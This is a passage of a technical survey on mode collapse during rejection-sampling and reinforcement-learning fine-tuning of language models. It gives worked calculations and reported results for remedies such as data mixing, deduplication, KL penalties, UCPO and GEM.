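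Fine-tuning can narrow short outputs even without feedback from the model's own samples, at least in simple games. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on moves in small board games became more accurate but often lost more entropy than the gain in accuracy required. Training on several optimal moves for each position preserved some of the variety. These results come mainly from one family of models.

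In reinforcement learning, whole types of action can disappear. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) used GRPO to train an agent that could zoom in on part of an image. The agent used this tool about 20% of the time early on, then stopped using it while its accuracy rose. The paper suggests that answering directly was easier to learn because it took fewer steps. Because accuracy improved, losing the tool may not have hurt the agent on those questions.

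*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) reports a similar narrowing in a model that assigned parts of a task to other models and tools. Without a reward for diversity, the number of different tools it used per task dropped quickly and stayed low, and its performance levelled off below that of the version with the reward.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes an agent whose search queries fell back on habitual patterns during GRPO. Its average entropy per token fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. Verma argues that particular over-confident tokens, which an average can't identify, drive such a decline. These averages also don't show how many different queries the agent still produced for the same question.

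## Remedies that change which samples are used

Some remedies change the training set, or the model that each round starts from, while keeping the fine-tuning loss the same. Most of them are easy to try, but few experiments have directly measured their effect on variety.

### Mixing original data into every round

A developer can add outputs from the original policy, or the human data it learned from, to the selected samples in every round. This limits the compounding of selection, because part of the training target never changes. Ferbach and colleagues analysed it for K-choice selection. If selected samples make up a share s of the training set, an ideal round gives

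p_new(y) = (1 − s) × p₀(y) + s × p(y) × H(y)

where p₀ is the original distribution and H is the selection multiplier from before.

The same calculation works for best-of-4. Suppose half the training set is original data, and take output D from the five-output example, which ranks highest and starts at 0.10. Best-of-4 picks D with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁴, so

p_new = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × (1 − (1 − p)⁴)

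D's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.22, 0.37, 0.47 and 0.51 over four rounds, then settles near 0.52. Without the original data, it would reach 0.999 after three rounds. The other outputs keep at least half their original probabilities, and entropy settles at 1.80 bits, down from 2.01. The final policy wins 72% of comparisons with the original. A policy trained with a single round of best-of-4 and no mixing wins 76%, but its entropy is only 1.24 bits.

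The result depends heavily on s, especially when the top output is rare. The table shows where the top output's probability settles under ideal best-of-4 training.

| Selected share of training set | Top output starts at 10% | Top output starts at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | Four in a million |
| 33% | 33% | 19% |
| 50% | 52% | 46% |
| 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

While an output is rare, each round multiplies its probability by about 4s. If s is above one quarter, the probability keeps growing until the output is common. If s is below one quarter, it levels off. Ferbach and colleagues prove a general version of this for K-choice selection. When s is less than 1/K, the KL divergence from the original policy never exceeds

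log((1 − s) / (1 − sK))

For K = 4 and s = 0.2, the limit is log 4, or 1.39 nats. The theorem gives no limit for the half-and-half case, because one half is more than one quarter.

A second theorem guarantees that reward still improves. The average of exp(r) stays above its original value by at least s(1 − s)² times the one-round gain that the earlier bound guarantees without mixing. This guarantee is weak. With two equally likely outputs, rewards of 1 and 0, K = 2 and s = 0.5, the guaranteed rise is 0.017, but the average settles 0.19 higher.

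They also tested mixing on CIFAR-10 images, with a classifier's confidence as the reward. Selected images made up a third of the training set. The ten classes stayed roughly equal in size, whereas training on selected images alone had made them increasingly unequal. The average reward rose and then levelled off.

Original data also counteract drift by restoring outputs that finite sampling has removed. Suppose there are five equally good outputs, and half the training weight goes to the original distribution and half to m samples from the current policy. The chance that two draws from the policy differ starts at 0.80 and settles, on average, at 0.77 for m = 8 and 0.60 for m = 1. Without the original data, this chance would fall to zero.

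Mixing in original data also preserves bad outputs. E, the worst of the five, never falls below half its original 5% unless the developer filters the original data. A smaller share of original data preserves fewer bad outputs but does little to prevent collapse. At the 1% share that human translations had in ReST's German–English pool, D would still settle at 99%.

### Keeping every passing sample

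Replacing best-of-n with a fixed threshold affects both selection and drift. Samples that pass no longer compete with one another, and the number of samples kept, m, rises from 1 to however many pass.

Experiments on training with more solutions per problem measured accuracy rather than variety. *CoScale-RL* (2026) trained models on increasing numbers of solutions to the same 90 problems. Pass@1 and pass@16 both rose, and adding solutions worked better than adding new problems with one solution each. Some problems needed many training solutions before the model could solve them even once in 16 attempts. But the gains were on problems from the training set, so memorisation may explain part of them.

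Drawing more samples per question does not always improve accuracy. *AdaSTaR* (Koh, Oh and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of STaR on six reasoning datasets. When versions that trained on every correct sample drew five samples per question instead of two, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 74.6% to 77.0%, with about four times the training compute. On CLadder, a set of questions about cause and effect, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 80.0%, but in that comparison the five-sample version also lacked the hints that STaR gives after a failure.

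Keeping every sample that passes also favours easy prompts. When the reward is a graded score, the developer has to accept some outputs that are worse than the best one.

### Removing duplicates and capping samples

Deduplication counts repeated copies of an output only once, so it reduces any lead one output has over the others, whatever the cause. An output with a probability of 1% has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 samples, and if it appears, it counts as much as any other.

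Rare mistakes gain weight in the same way. A solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning counts as much as a sound one that the model found 50 times.

Capping the number of samples per prompt, as Singh and colleagues did with a limit of ten correct solutions per problem, balances training across problems but not across the solutions to each problem. If one solution accounts for 90% of the correct samples, about nine of ten chosen at random will be copies of it. The cap also lowers m, which speeds up drift. Limiting the copies of each distinct output keeps one solution from filling most of the sample, provided that a program can tell which outputs are the same.

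For mathematics, Yuan and colleagues treated solutions with the same list of equations as duplicates. They compared keeping one solution per distinct list with keeping all the correct solutions out of 100 samples. Accuracy was similar, with deduplication ahead on three of four models, and training on the smaller set took much less time. The rule still overcounts methods, since it treats 3 + 4 = 7 and 4 + 3 = 7 as different.

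Each additional distinct solution takes more samples to find. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the number of distinct solutions per question rose from 2.93 with 25 samples to 3.94 with 50 and 5.25 with 100, an increase of about a third with each doubling. At that rate, 400 samples from one model would give about nine. Pooling 100 samples from each of four models gave 12.84, evidently because different models find different solutions.

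Training on the pooled solutions raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K to 49.3%, compared with 41.7% for training on its own samples and 35.9% for training on human solutions alone. It also increased variety: out of 100 samples per test question, models trained on the pool more often produced over ten distinct correct calculations, whereas models trained only on human solutions rarely produced more than eight. This is some of the best evidence for any remedy in this group, although it covers a single round and relies on samples from other models.

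Deduplication does not prevent a model from getting worse when the filter is weak. In *Learning to Reason via Self-Iterative Process Feedback for Small Language Models*, Chen, Wang and Zhang (2024) removed duplicates by reasoning path for mathematics and by edit distance (the number of small changes needed to turn one program into another) for code. Over repeated rounds, the methods that judged samples only by the final answer improved and then got worse, while those that also scored each reasoning step kept improving. The study measured only accuracy, so the decline may have come from bad reasoning rather than lost variety.

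Diverse Preference Optimization goes further than deduplication by preferring rare good outputs to common ones.

### Restarting from the base model

Restarting each round from the base model does not remove the feedback through the model's own samples, but it can act like mixing in original data if fine-tuning is incomplete. Suppose each round moves the model's probabilities halfway to the distribution of the selected samples. A model that restarts ends the round halfway between the base policy and the selected samples. This gives the half-and-half equation above, so D settles at 0.52. If the model instead continues from its latest version, it ends the round halfway between that version and the selected samples, and D still approaches 1. Real fine-tuning does not move every probability by the same fraction, but the calculation shows how a restart could preserve variety.

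The evidence on accuracy conflicts. Singh and colleagues found that restarting helped on tasks outside the training set, but Koh and colleagues found that continuing was better on the tasks they trained for. Across all of Koh and colleagues' experiments, continuing took less compute and raised average accuracy from 73.6% to 79.0% for STaR, and from 67.8% to 78.8% for a version that trains on every correct sample.

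These averages depend heavily on CLadder, where continuing raised STaR's accuracy from 53.4% to 94.2%. On the other five datasets in the main comparison, the gain averaged about two points for STaR and six for the other version. Koh and colleagues did not measure how restarting affected variety.

### Running fewer rounds

Stopping training early limits every cause of collapse that accumulates over rounds, but it gives up any later gains. The best number of rounds also varies widely. In Koh and colleagues' experiments, STaR without restarts was most accurate after three rounds on GSM8K and after 28 on CLadder. Their first round used only 320 training samples, and each later round used 20% more, so one of these rounds is much smaller than a round of ReST-EM.

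Using fewer rounds with a larger n does not weaken selection, since one ideal round of best-of-64 selects as strongly as three rounds of best-of-4. Because accuracy can keep rising while variety falls, a developer who cares about variety should measure it after each round and keep earlier versions of the model to return to.

### Balancing training across prompts

Koh and colleagues' method, AdaSTaR, addresses the imbalance between easy and hard prompts. In one dataset, ordinary STaR trained on some easy questions 10 to 13 times in ten rounds and on hard ones only once or twice. Of the quarter of questions trained on most, 91.2% were still in that quarter three rounds later.

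AdaSTaR chooses the questions for each round as follows:

1. It takes the questions that have gone longest without being sampled. Among ties, it starts with those the model answered correctly least often last time.
2. It samples answers until it has enough correct ones for the round.
3. After training, it updates the records of only a fraction α² of the sampled questions, starting with those of highest priority. Here α is the model's accuracy during training.

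The last step makes the early rounds easier. At an accuracy of 50%, AdaSTaR updates the records of only a quarter of the questions. The rest, including many easy ones, keep their place in the queue and soon come up again.

The table gives averages over the six datasets. The spread is the standard deviation of how often the method trained on each question, so a lower number means more even training.

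| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy without CLadder | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR without restarts | 75.9% | 72.2% | 1.72 |
| Balancing only (no step 3) | 68.3% | 71.5% | 1.44 |
| AdaSTaR | 77.8% | 74.2% | 1.45 |

Balancing the training without the rest of the method lowered accuracy, mostly because of a drop on CLadder from 94.2% to 52.4%. Koh and colleagues suggest that harder questions bring in more samples with faulty reasoning. In a GPT-4o check of samples from four datasets, balancing increased the rate of correct answers with flawed reasoning by 9%. The full method kept training as even as balancing alone did but was more accurate, and it used 58.6% less compute on average than the most accurate competing method.

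None of this measures variety among the answers to one question. AdaSTaR draws only two samples per question, so m is at most 2 in any round. AdaSTaR could help indirectly by keeping a few easy prompts from shaping the shared parameters, but it does not correct one answer's existing lead.

### Alternating between conflicting rewards

In the 2026 proposal by Falahati and colleagues, described earlier, each selection uses one of two conflicting rewards, chosen at random, so no single ranking determines every selection.

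Under the idealised conditions given earlier, their main theorem limits how far the final mixture can stray from q, the probability of using the first reward. Let κ₁ measure how strongly the first reward also favours the second one's favourites, and let κ₂ measure the reverse. Both lie between 0 and 1 and shrink exponentially as the rewards become more opposed. If q is between κ₁ and 1 − κ₂, the share of the first reward's favourites eventually stays between

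(q − κ₁) / (1 − κ₁) and q / (1 − κ₂)

With q = 0.3 and both overlaps at 0.1, that is between 22% and 33%. With q = 0.1, the condition fails and the theorem no longer rules out collapse. Under a related result, a split of exactly q can be interpreted as the weighted Nash bargaining solution, a fair bargain in which q sets each side's influence.

They tested this on CIFAR-10, where each reward favoured one class of image. Entropy across the ten classes, which can't exceed 2.30 nats, rose with the number of rewards:

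| Rewards, equally weighted | Entropy across classes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.032 |
| 2 | 1.098 |
| 3 | 1.357 |
| 4 | 1.670 |
| 5 | 1.687 |

Unequal weights worked much worse. With two rewards, entropy was 0.791 at q = 0.4 but only 0.036 at q = 0.3. If the classes were well separated, the theorem would predict a share of about 30% and an entropy of at least about 0.61 at q = 0.3. The finite number of candidates or imperfect learning may explain the gap, and real training loops have both. The safe range for q therefore seems narrower in practice than in theory.

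In a simpler experiment on language, they retrained GPT-2, a small language model, with two rewards for different text lengths. The lengths stayed more varied when the targets were further apart. This is evidence that the mechanism works for text, but length doesn't measure variety in content.

The method needs preferences that conflict strongly. In a simulation with two target points, the policy collapsed to a compromise when the targets were close together. A checker that marks every correct answer 1 provides only one preference. Adding a second to alternate with means deciding what kind of variety the model should keep.

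### Fine-tuning on the target distribution

Skobelev and colleagues showed in September 2026 that more fine-tuning data from the target population reduces excess collisions. This remedy replaces self-selected samples with an outside source. They prove that

|C(target) − C(model)| ≤ √KL(target ‖ model)

where C is collision probability. A KL divergence of 0.01 nats, for example, allows a gap of at most 0.1. If enough data bring the model close to the target distribution, its variety has to approach the target's as well.

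In their survey experiments, the median ratio of model to human collisions stayed within 10% of 1 for every model and survey once training used more than about 3,000 human answers. Smaller datasets sometimes moved the ratio further from 1. One model that started close to the human level rose to 2.22 on the General Social Survey before recovering.

They also trained the models on human solutions to programming problems and compared how varied the programs' structures were. Two models started out less varied than people and two more varied. All four moved towards the human level, so training on target data can reduce variety as well as restore it.

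These results are compatible with collapse under self-selected data. Human survey answers stay the same however often the model trains on them, whereas the target in rejection-sampling fine-tuning is the set of selected samples, which becomes narrower each round. A model that matched its target's variety perfectly every round would therefore still collapse. In the five-output example, the collision probability is 0.285 for the original policy. For the best-of-4 winners, it is 0.47 in the first round, 0.70 in the second and nearly 1.00 in the third.

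If a model exactly copies the frequencies of m samples, sampling error makes its expected collision probability exceed the target's, C, by (1 − C)/m. This is the drift formula in another form. With human data the target is fixed, so more data reduce the error, but in a self-training loop the error becomes part of the next target.

The cost is collecting thousands of representative human outputs. The model also learns the target's faults, since nothing in this training selects for quality.

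### Why a higher temperature cannot restore lost outputs

Raising the sampling temperature makes the samples more varied with almost no extra compute, and it works reasonably well while alternatives are still common. If the model is choosing between two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10%, a temperature of 1.5 changes them to 81% and 19%.

Raising the sampling temperature works badly once an alternative has almost disappeared. At temperature T, each token's probability becomes proportional to p^(1/T), where p is its probability at T = 1. Suppose one token has nearly all the probability, an acceptable alternative has one in a million, and 100,000 unsuitable tokens have one in a billion each. At T = 2, the alternative rises to only 0.024%, while the unsuitable tokens together rise from 0.01% to 76%. A filter could reject the unsuitable tokens, but the developer would still need about 4,000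 samples on average to see the alternative once.

Temperature also never changes how tokens rank by probability, so it can't make a suppressed alternative more likely than the top token. Many set-ups limit the choice of tokens further. Singh and colleagues sampled only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, which keeps out most nonsense but also excludes any alternative ranked lower, whatever the temperature.

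Yuan and colleagues hit this limit with their 33-billion-parameter model, which produced fewer distinct solutions at a temperature of 1.0 than the smaller models did at 0.7. They expect that a better setting exists, but finding it would require many more samples from a model that takes a lot of compute to run.

If a collapsed policy gives an output almost no probability, that output has to come from another source, such as the original data, a different model or an earlier version of the policy. One way to use an earlier version is to average its weights with the current ones, as Dang and colleagues did.

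## Remedies that change the training objective

Developers can try to reduce mode collapse by changing the training objective while keeping the same data. The usual remedies add a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model or an entropy bonus for spreading probability across more outputs. Newer ones give rare good outputs extra reward or weight, or change the fine-tuning loss. Most of the experiments used online reinforcement learning, where the policy samples fresh outputs throughout training, so applying their results to rejection-sampling fine-tuning is partly inference.

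### What a KL penalty aims for

The penalised objective is

J(π) = average of r(y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Its best policy is the one DPO also aims for:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

To derive this, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β × log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β × log Z, and substitute that into the objective:

J(π) = β × log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π equals π*. For any two outputs, Z cancels:

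log(π*(y₁) / π*(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues use this ratio in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026) to argue that the objective itself can specify a collapsed policy, in which case even perfect training with unlimited data would produce one. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the reference model's probability ratio between the better and worse outputs by e¹⁰⁰. The rewards for The Corner Loaf and The Golden Crust differ by only 0.02, but that still gives a factor of 485 million.

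*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every output the reference model can produce keeps a nonzero probability. The proof is correct, but that probability can be as low as one in 485 million, which is too low for users to see the output in practice.

### Two equally good outputs

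Equal rewards cause a different problem, because training then preserves the reference model's preference among correct outputs. Suppose the reference model gives correct output A 45% of the time, correct output B 5% and wrong outputs 50%, and that correct outputs have a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. Since A and B have the same reward, A stays nine times as likely as B at every penalty weight β. A weaker penalty removes the wrong outputs but doesn't make B more likely relative to A.

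GX-Chen and colleagues correct this by rescaling the rewards, a method they call MARA. It takes the good output that the reference model finds most likely as an anchor, z, and changes the reward of every output that passes a threshold to

r(z) + β × log(π_ref(z) / π_ref(y))

A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1. At β = 0.1, B's reward becomes 1 + 0.1 × log 9, or about 1.22, which exactly offsets B's lower starting probability.

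| Ideal policy | A | B | Wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 65.8% | 7.3% | 26.9% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 90% | 10% | Under 0.01% |
| KL penalty with rescaled rewards, β = 0.1 | 50% | 50% | Under 0.01% |

In one test of reward rescaling, Qwen2.5-3B had to answer "1" or "2" inside XML tags, and either number earned a reward of 1. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs ended up giving a single answer, usually "1", which the base model preferred. With rescaled rewards, many runs learned the format and still gave both numbers about equally often.

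The theory explains only part of this result. A policy at the exact optimum would have kept the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, but most runs lost one of the answers altogether. Drift or feedback during training probably explains the rest.

The rescaling could reward answers for being longer. If a model averages 0.5 nats per token, a 300-token answer has a log-probability about 100 nats lower than a 100-token answer. At β = 0.01, the longer answer would get an extra bonus of 1, equal to the full reward for a correct answer.

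### Why entropy bonuses are hard to tune

An entropy bonus adds τ × H(π) to the average reward, where H is the policy's entropy. It is closely related to the KL penalty, since

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + Σ π(y) × log π_ref(y)

If the reference model assigned every output the same probability, the last term would be constant, and a KL penalty would be equivalent to an entropy bonus. The best policy under an entropy bonus is therefore proportional to exp(r(y)/τ). This policy gives equally good outputs equal probability, which a KL penalty does not guarantee, but small differences in reward still produce large differences in probability when τ is small.

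The bonus also shifts probability towards wrong outputs, because they vastly outnumber correct ones. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token outputs. If only one is right, the ideal policy gives it at least half the probability only when τ is below about 0.018. For a 1,000-token output, τ must be below about 0.00009. Real training stops long before this ideal, so larger values can work, but no single value suits every task.

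Every wrong output keeps some probability at any positive τ, because exp(0/τ) is 1. Lochab and colleagues' argument that a small enough τ would remove wrong outputs completely is therefore not quite right. They also point out that when every sample for a prompt is correct, GRPO's advantages are all zero and only the bonus still acts, which pushes the policy towards wrong outputs. This happens most often on easy prompts.

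They tried four coefficients between 0.0005 and 0.005 on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. The best one raised average pass@64 from 81.85% to 82.04%. The smallest lowered the average to 80.31%, with a gain of about five points on one contest set and a loss of ten on another. A coefficient that adjusts during training, like the one Jin and colleagues used, may do better.

KL penalties need tuning too. Sinha and colleagues describe them as merely opposing collapse, and argue that with their inverse-probability correction, the penalty only has to control how close the policy stays to the reference model. *SAGE* warns that models may exploit flaws in the reward if the penalty is removed, and instead reshapes the reference distribution to favour less common lines of reasoning where the model is uncertain.

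### Rewarding unlikely proofs

In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. They used GRPO on 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each. On 200 other theorems, training clearly improved pass@1 to pass@16, but with hundreds of attempts per theorem, the trained model proved fewer theorems than the original.

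To find out why, they ranked the correct proofs of 800 theorems by the probability the model gave them before training. GRPO usually made the most likely proofs more probable, but almost never did so for the least likely ones. They call this rank bias and suspect that the optimiser causes it, since the loss itself does not favour likely proofs.

Their remedy, the unlikeliness reward, reduces the reward for correct proofs that the current policy already finds likely:

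rᵢ = Rᵢ × (1 − 0.25 × (G − rankᵢ) / G)

Rᵢ is 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise, G is the number of samples, and rank 1 is the most likely sample. In a group of four where only the most and least likely proofs are correct, their rewards are 0.81 and 1. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of 0.78 and 1.19. Both advantages would otherwise be 1.

When most samples are correct, training can lower the probability of correct proofs, contrary to He and colleagues' claim that correctness still decides the direction of every update. If only the least likely of 32 proofs is wrong, the group's average reward is 0.85, and the 12 likeliest proofs fall below it, so training makes them less likely even though they are correct. This may help variety, since the number of unique proofs first dropped and later recovered, whereas it kept falling with the other versions.

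The table shows how many training theorems each version solved in a single pass. The model had not trained on a theorem before attempting it.

| Training | Passes over each batch | KL coefficient | Theorems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7,707 |
| Default GRPO | 1 | 0.02 | 7,860 |
| GRPO | 2 | 0.10 | 8,008 |
| GRPO | 3 | 0.10 | 8,006 |
| GRPO with unlikeliness reward | 1 | 0.10 | 8,023 |
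| GRPO with unlikeliness reward | 2 | 0.10 | 8,065 |

The best version solved 205 more theorems than default GRPO, but it also used a stronger KL penalty and two passes over each batch. With those settings held equal, adding the unlikeliness reward solved 57 more theorems. A stronger KL penalty alone stopped performance from declining when the model was given many attempts, but it didn't improve much on the untrained model.

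He and colleagues suggest that extra passes helped because likely proofs soon reach the clipping limit, so later steps act on the other proofs. In experiments by Jin and colleagues, however, extra updates per batch sharply lowered entropy. The two studies differ in model, task and penalty, so changing the number of updates is not a dependable remedy.

Almost all the proofs were shorter than 512 tokens, and He and colleagues left long reasoning to future work.

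### Spreading probability over correct outputs

Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), from Lochab and colleagues, targets an even split directly. For one prompt, it maximises

log Z − τ × KL(u ‖ q)

Here Z is the total probability of correct outputs, q is how the policy divides that total among them, and u is an even division. Unlike an entropy bonus, the second term does not raise the probability of wrong outputs.

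The direction of the divergence matters when an output has almost disappeared. If q gives two correct outputs probabilities of 99.9% and 0.1%, the penalty pushes up the rare one's score at a rate of 0.499τ. An entropy bonus on q would push it up at only 0.007τ, because the bonus weights each output by its current probability.

In practice, UCPO redistributes GRPO's total advantage for the n correct samples, with weights

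wᵢ = (1 − τ)/n + τ × vᵢ / Σvⱼ, where vᵢ = 1/π(yᵢ)

Suppose τ is 0.2 and the correct samples are three copies of A, which has a probability of 30%, and one of B, which has 5%. Each copy of A gets a weight of 0.22 and B gets 0.33, instead of 0.25 each. An output that is never sampled gets no weight, so UCPO can't recover it.

Training used 10,000 competition problems, with solutions of up to 3,072 or 4,096 tokens. The scores are averages over five mathematics test sets.

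| Model | pass@1, GRPO | pass@1, UCPO | pass@64, GRPO | pass@64, entropy bonus | pass@64, UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 75.0% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 81.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 69.0% | 73.2% |

UCPO had the highest average pass@64 on all three models, although a method that adds entropy to the advantages came within 0.2 points on the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The largest gain, 13 points for Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024, amounts to four problems out of 30.

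Lochab and colleagues got a consistent result with a more direct measure, the share of formulas in each correct solution that appeared in no other correct solution to the same problem. This share rose from 0.182 with GRPO to 0.215 with UCPO, and fell to 0.154 with an entropy bonus.

Giving rare solutions more weight did not always help. On the smallest model, average pass@64 over four sets was 84.5% at τ = 0.2 but 80.9% at τ = 0.5, below GRPO's 81.9%. Lochab and colleagues blame the drop on noisy weights, which is plausible for long texts. Two solutions can easily differ by ten nats in log-probability, a factor of 22,000, so nearly all of the τ share may go to the least likely sample. Their theory treats each output as a whole reasoning strategy, but the weights depend on the probability of the exact text. A common strategy written in unusual words can therefore get as much extra weight as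 a new strategy.

### Penalising the loss of earlier outputs

The usual KL penalty, called reverse KL or KL(π ‖ π_ref), averages over the policy's own outputs. Forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference model's outputs instead and becomes very large if the policy gives one of them almost no probability.

Using forward KL as the penalty does not guarantee variety. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the best policy is then proportional to π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Outputs with equal rewards therefore again keep the reference model's imbalance. In the example with A and B, β = 0.1 gives A 85.7% and B 9.5%. Wrong outputs keep 4.8%, far more than under reverse KL, because forward KL penalizes dropping any output the reference model produces, including bad ones.

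Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, avoid this with a method called DPH-RL, which applies the penalty only where the original model was already reliable. It works as follows:

1. Before training, sample eight answers per prompt from the original model.
2. Set aside prompts with at least six correct answers (seven for Qwen models). Draw one more answer for each and save it if it is correct.
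3. Train on the remaining prompts with reinforcement learning and no KL penalty.
4. On the prompts set aside, apply a forward-KL loss to the saved answers.

The loss on a saved answer a is log π_ref(a) − log π(a), where π is the policy being trained. Only the second term depends on the policy, so the gradient is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning on that answer. Adding this loss therefore amounts to mixing filtered outputs from the original model into the training data. A reverse-KL penalty estimated from the policy's own samples gives no direct signal about an output the policy has stopped producing, but a saved answer stays in the dataset and continues to provide one.

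Another version uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. It is gentler, but its pull on a saved answer weakens as the answer's probability approaches zero. By the published formula, the pull is 0.10 when the answer has half its original probability and 0.02 when it has 1% of it, while the pull of forward KL stays at 1.

Li and colleagues tested both versions on SQL, the language of database queries, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The Bird test set matches the training data, while the Spider test set contains queries of a different kind.

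| Training | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, greedy | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% |
| GRPO | 58.5% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 80.6% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% |
| Forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 76.0% | 84.1% |

Both versions reduced pass@16 from the original model's level, but by less than GRPO did. The direction of the divergence seems to matter in this set-up. Across three intermediate divergences, pass@16 on Spider rose from 80.1% to 82.5% to 83.6% as the divergence moved closer to forward KL.

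The method works with few saved prompts. Li and colleagues set aside only the 692 of 8,958 prompts on which all eight answers were correct, and kept all eight answers for each. With this set, the Jensen–Shannon version reached 73.5% on Bird and 87.2% on Spider. Applying the loss to every prompt raised these to 76.6% and 90.3%, but greedy accuracy on Bird fell to 57.4%, below GRPO's. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had an average pass@k of 70.7% with the Jensen–Shannon version and 67.7% with GRPO.

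Other methods match a target distribution instead of protecting the reference model. *Beyond Mode Collapse* builds a target from each group of samples and approximates the forward KL divergence towards it. *MaD-RL* (2026) assumes that the developer knows the right distribution, and estimates the policy's distribution by counting its outputs. Counting only works when outputs repeat, so the method suits labels and other short answers better than essays.

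### A fine-tuning loss that preserves variety

GEM changes the ordinary fine-tuning loss and needs no reward. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, start from the fact that each training step lowers every other token's score in proportion to its probability, π(v). GEM lowers it in proportion to q(v) instead, where

q(v) ∝ π(v)^(1/β)

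and β is between 0 and 1. The training token's own score rises by 1 − q of that token. At β = 1 this is ordinary fine-tuning. At β = 0.7, their setting, q exaggerates the differences between tokens, so most of the reduction falls on common alternatives and rare ones lose less.

On average, the scores stop changing when q equals the distribution p of the training data, which happens when π is proportional to p^β. If two tokens make up 90% and 10% of the data, the model settles at probabilities of 82% and 18%. In the ideal case, sampling from an ordinary fine-tuned model at a temperature of 1.43 would give the same probabilities.

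They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for three passes on answers written by several other models:

| Measure | Ordinary loss | GEM |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Programming problems, pass@100 | 75.5% | 82.5% |
| Programming, direct generation | 32.7% | 32.6% |
| Average drop on six general tests | 1.5 points | 0.3 points |

The extra variety did not reduce the quality of single answers, which is a better result than raising the sampling temperature usually gives.

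GEM can replace the loss in rejection-sampling fine-tuning with no other change, but Li and colleagues left training on best-of-n samples to future work. The formula suggests that the benefit would depend on how the developer selects samples. For example, suppose two one-token outputs both pass a fixed threshold and start with probabilities of 90% and 10%. With unlimited samples and perfect learning, GEM at β = 0.7 would lower the common output's probability to 82%, 75% and 68% over three rounds, counteracting drift.

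GEM slows the collapse under best-of-4 but doesn't stop it. If the worse of two outputs starts at 50%, it falls to 13% after one round and 0.3% after two, compared with 6% and 0.002% under the ordinary loss. When the worse output is rare, a round of best-of-n changes its probability from ε to about ε^(nβ), so β would have to be below 1/n to stop the collapse. GEM also can't preserve variety if the training set holds a single winner that the model sees repeatedly. For the bakery prompt, four steps on The Corner Loaf would raise its probability to 73% rather than the ordinary loss's 80%, and more steps would keep moving it toward 100%.

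### Protecting the choice of content

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* separates what a text is about from how the model writes it. During pre-training, each passage follows tags for its topic, location, characters and so on. Fine-tuning then trains the model to write a response given its tags, but excludes the tags from the loss. To answer a prompt, the model first generates tags and then writes a text to match.

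Average entropy over eight attributes of a 2.5-billion-parameter model's stories was 8.56 before fine-tuning, 6.88 after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.30 with this method. The method needs tags both in pre-training and at generation time. Without tags in pre-training, the 1-billion-parameter model's entropy fell from 7.67 to 7.06, and without tags at generation time it fell to 6.48.

One experiment is relevant to training on selected samples, although it did not use any. The researchers fine-tuned models on about 200,000 stories covering 5, 14 or 48 topics. With ordinary fine-tuning, models trained on less varied stories also wrote less varied stories, as they would when selection narrows the data from round to round. The variety of the models' stories depended much less on the training set after fine-tuning with tags, and the variety of the stories' personas hardly changed.

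A JSON record has explicit fields, so a developer might in the same way leave a field that can vary freely, such as "colour", out of the loss. Training would then stop directly reinforcing the colours in the top-ranked samples. This is untested, and training on the other fields could still shift the colours because all fields share the same model parameters.

### Which remedies fit rejection-sampling fine-tuning

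| Remedy | Use in rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty or entropy bonus | Possible as an extra loss term | Many kinds of output |
| GEM | Replaces the loss | Chat, code and mathematics |
| Forward KL on saved answers | Adds saved answers to the training set | SQL and mathematics |
| Annotations | Possible if pre-training included them | Stories and chat |
| UCPO | Its weights could apply to the kept samples | Long mathematical reasoning only |
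| Unlikeliness reward | Needs online reinforcement learning | Short Lean proofs |
| Rescaled rewards | Needs online reinforcement learning | One-digit answers, chat and molecules |

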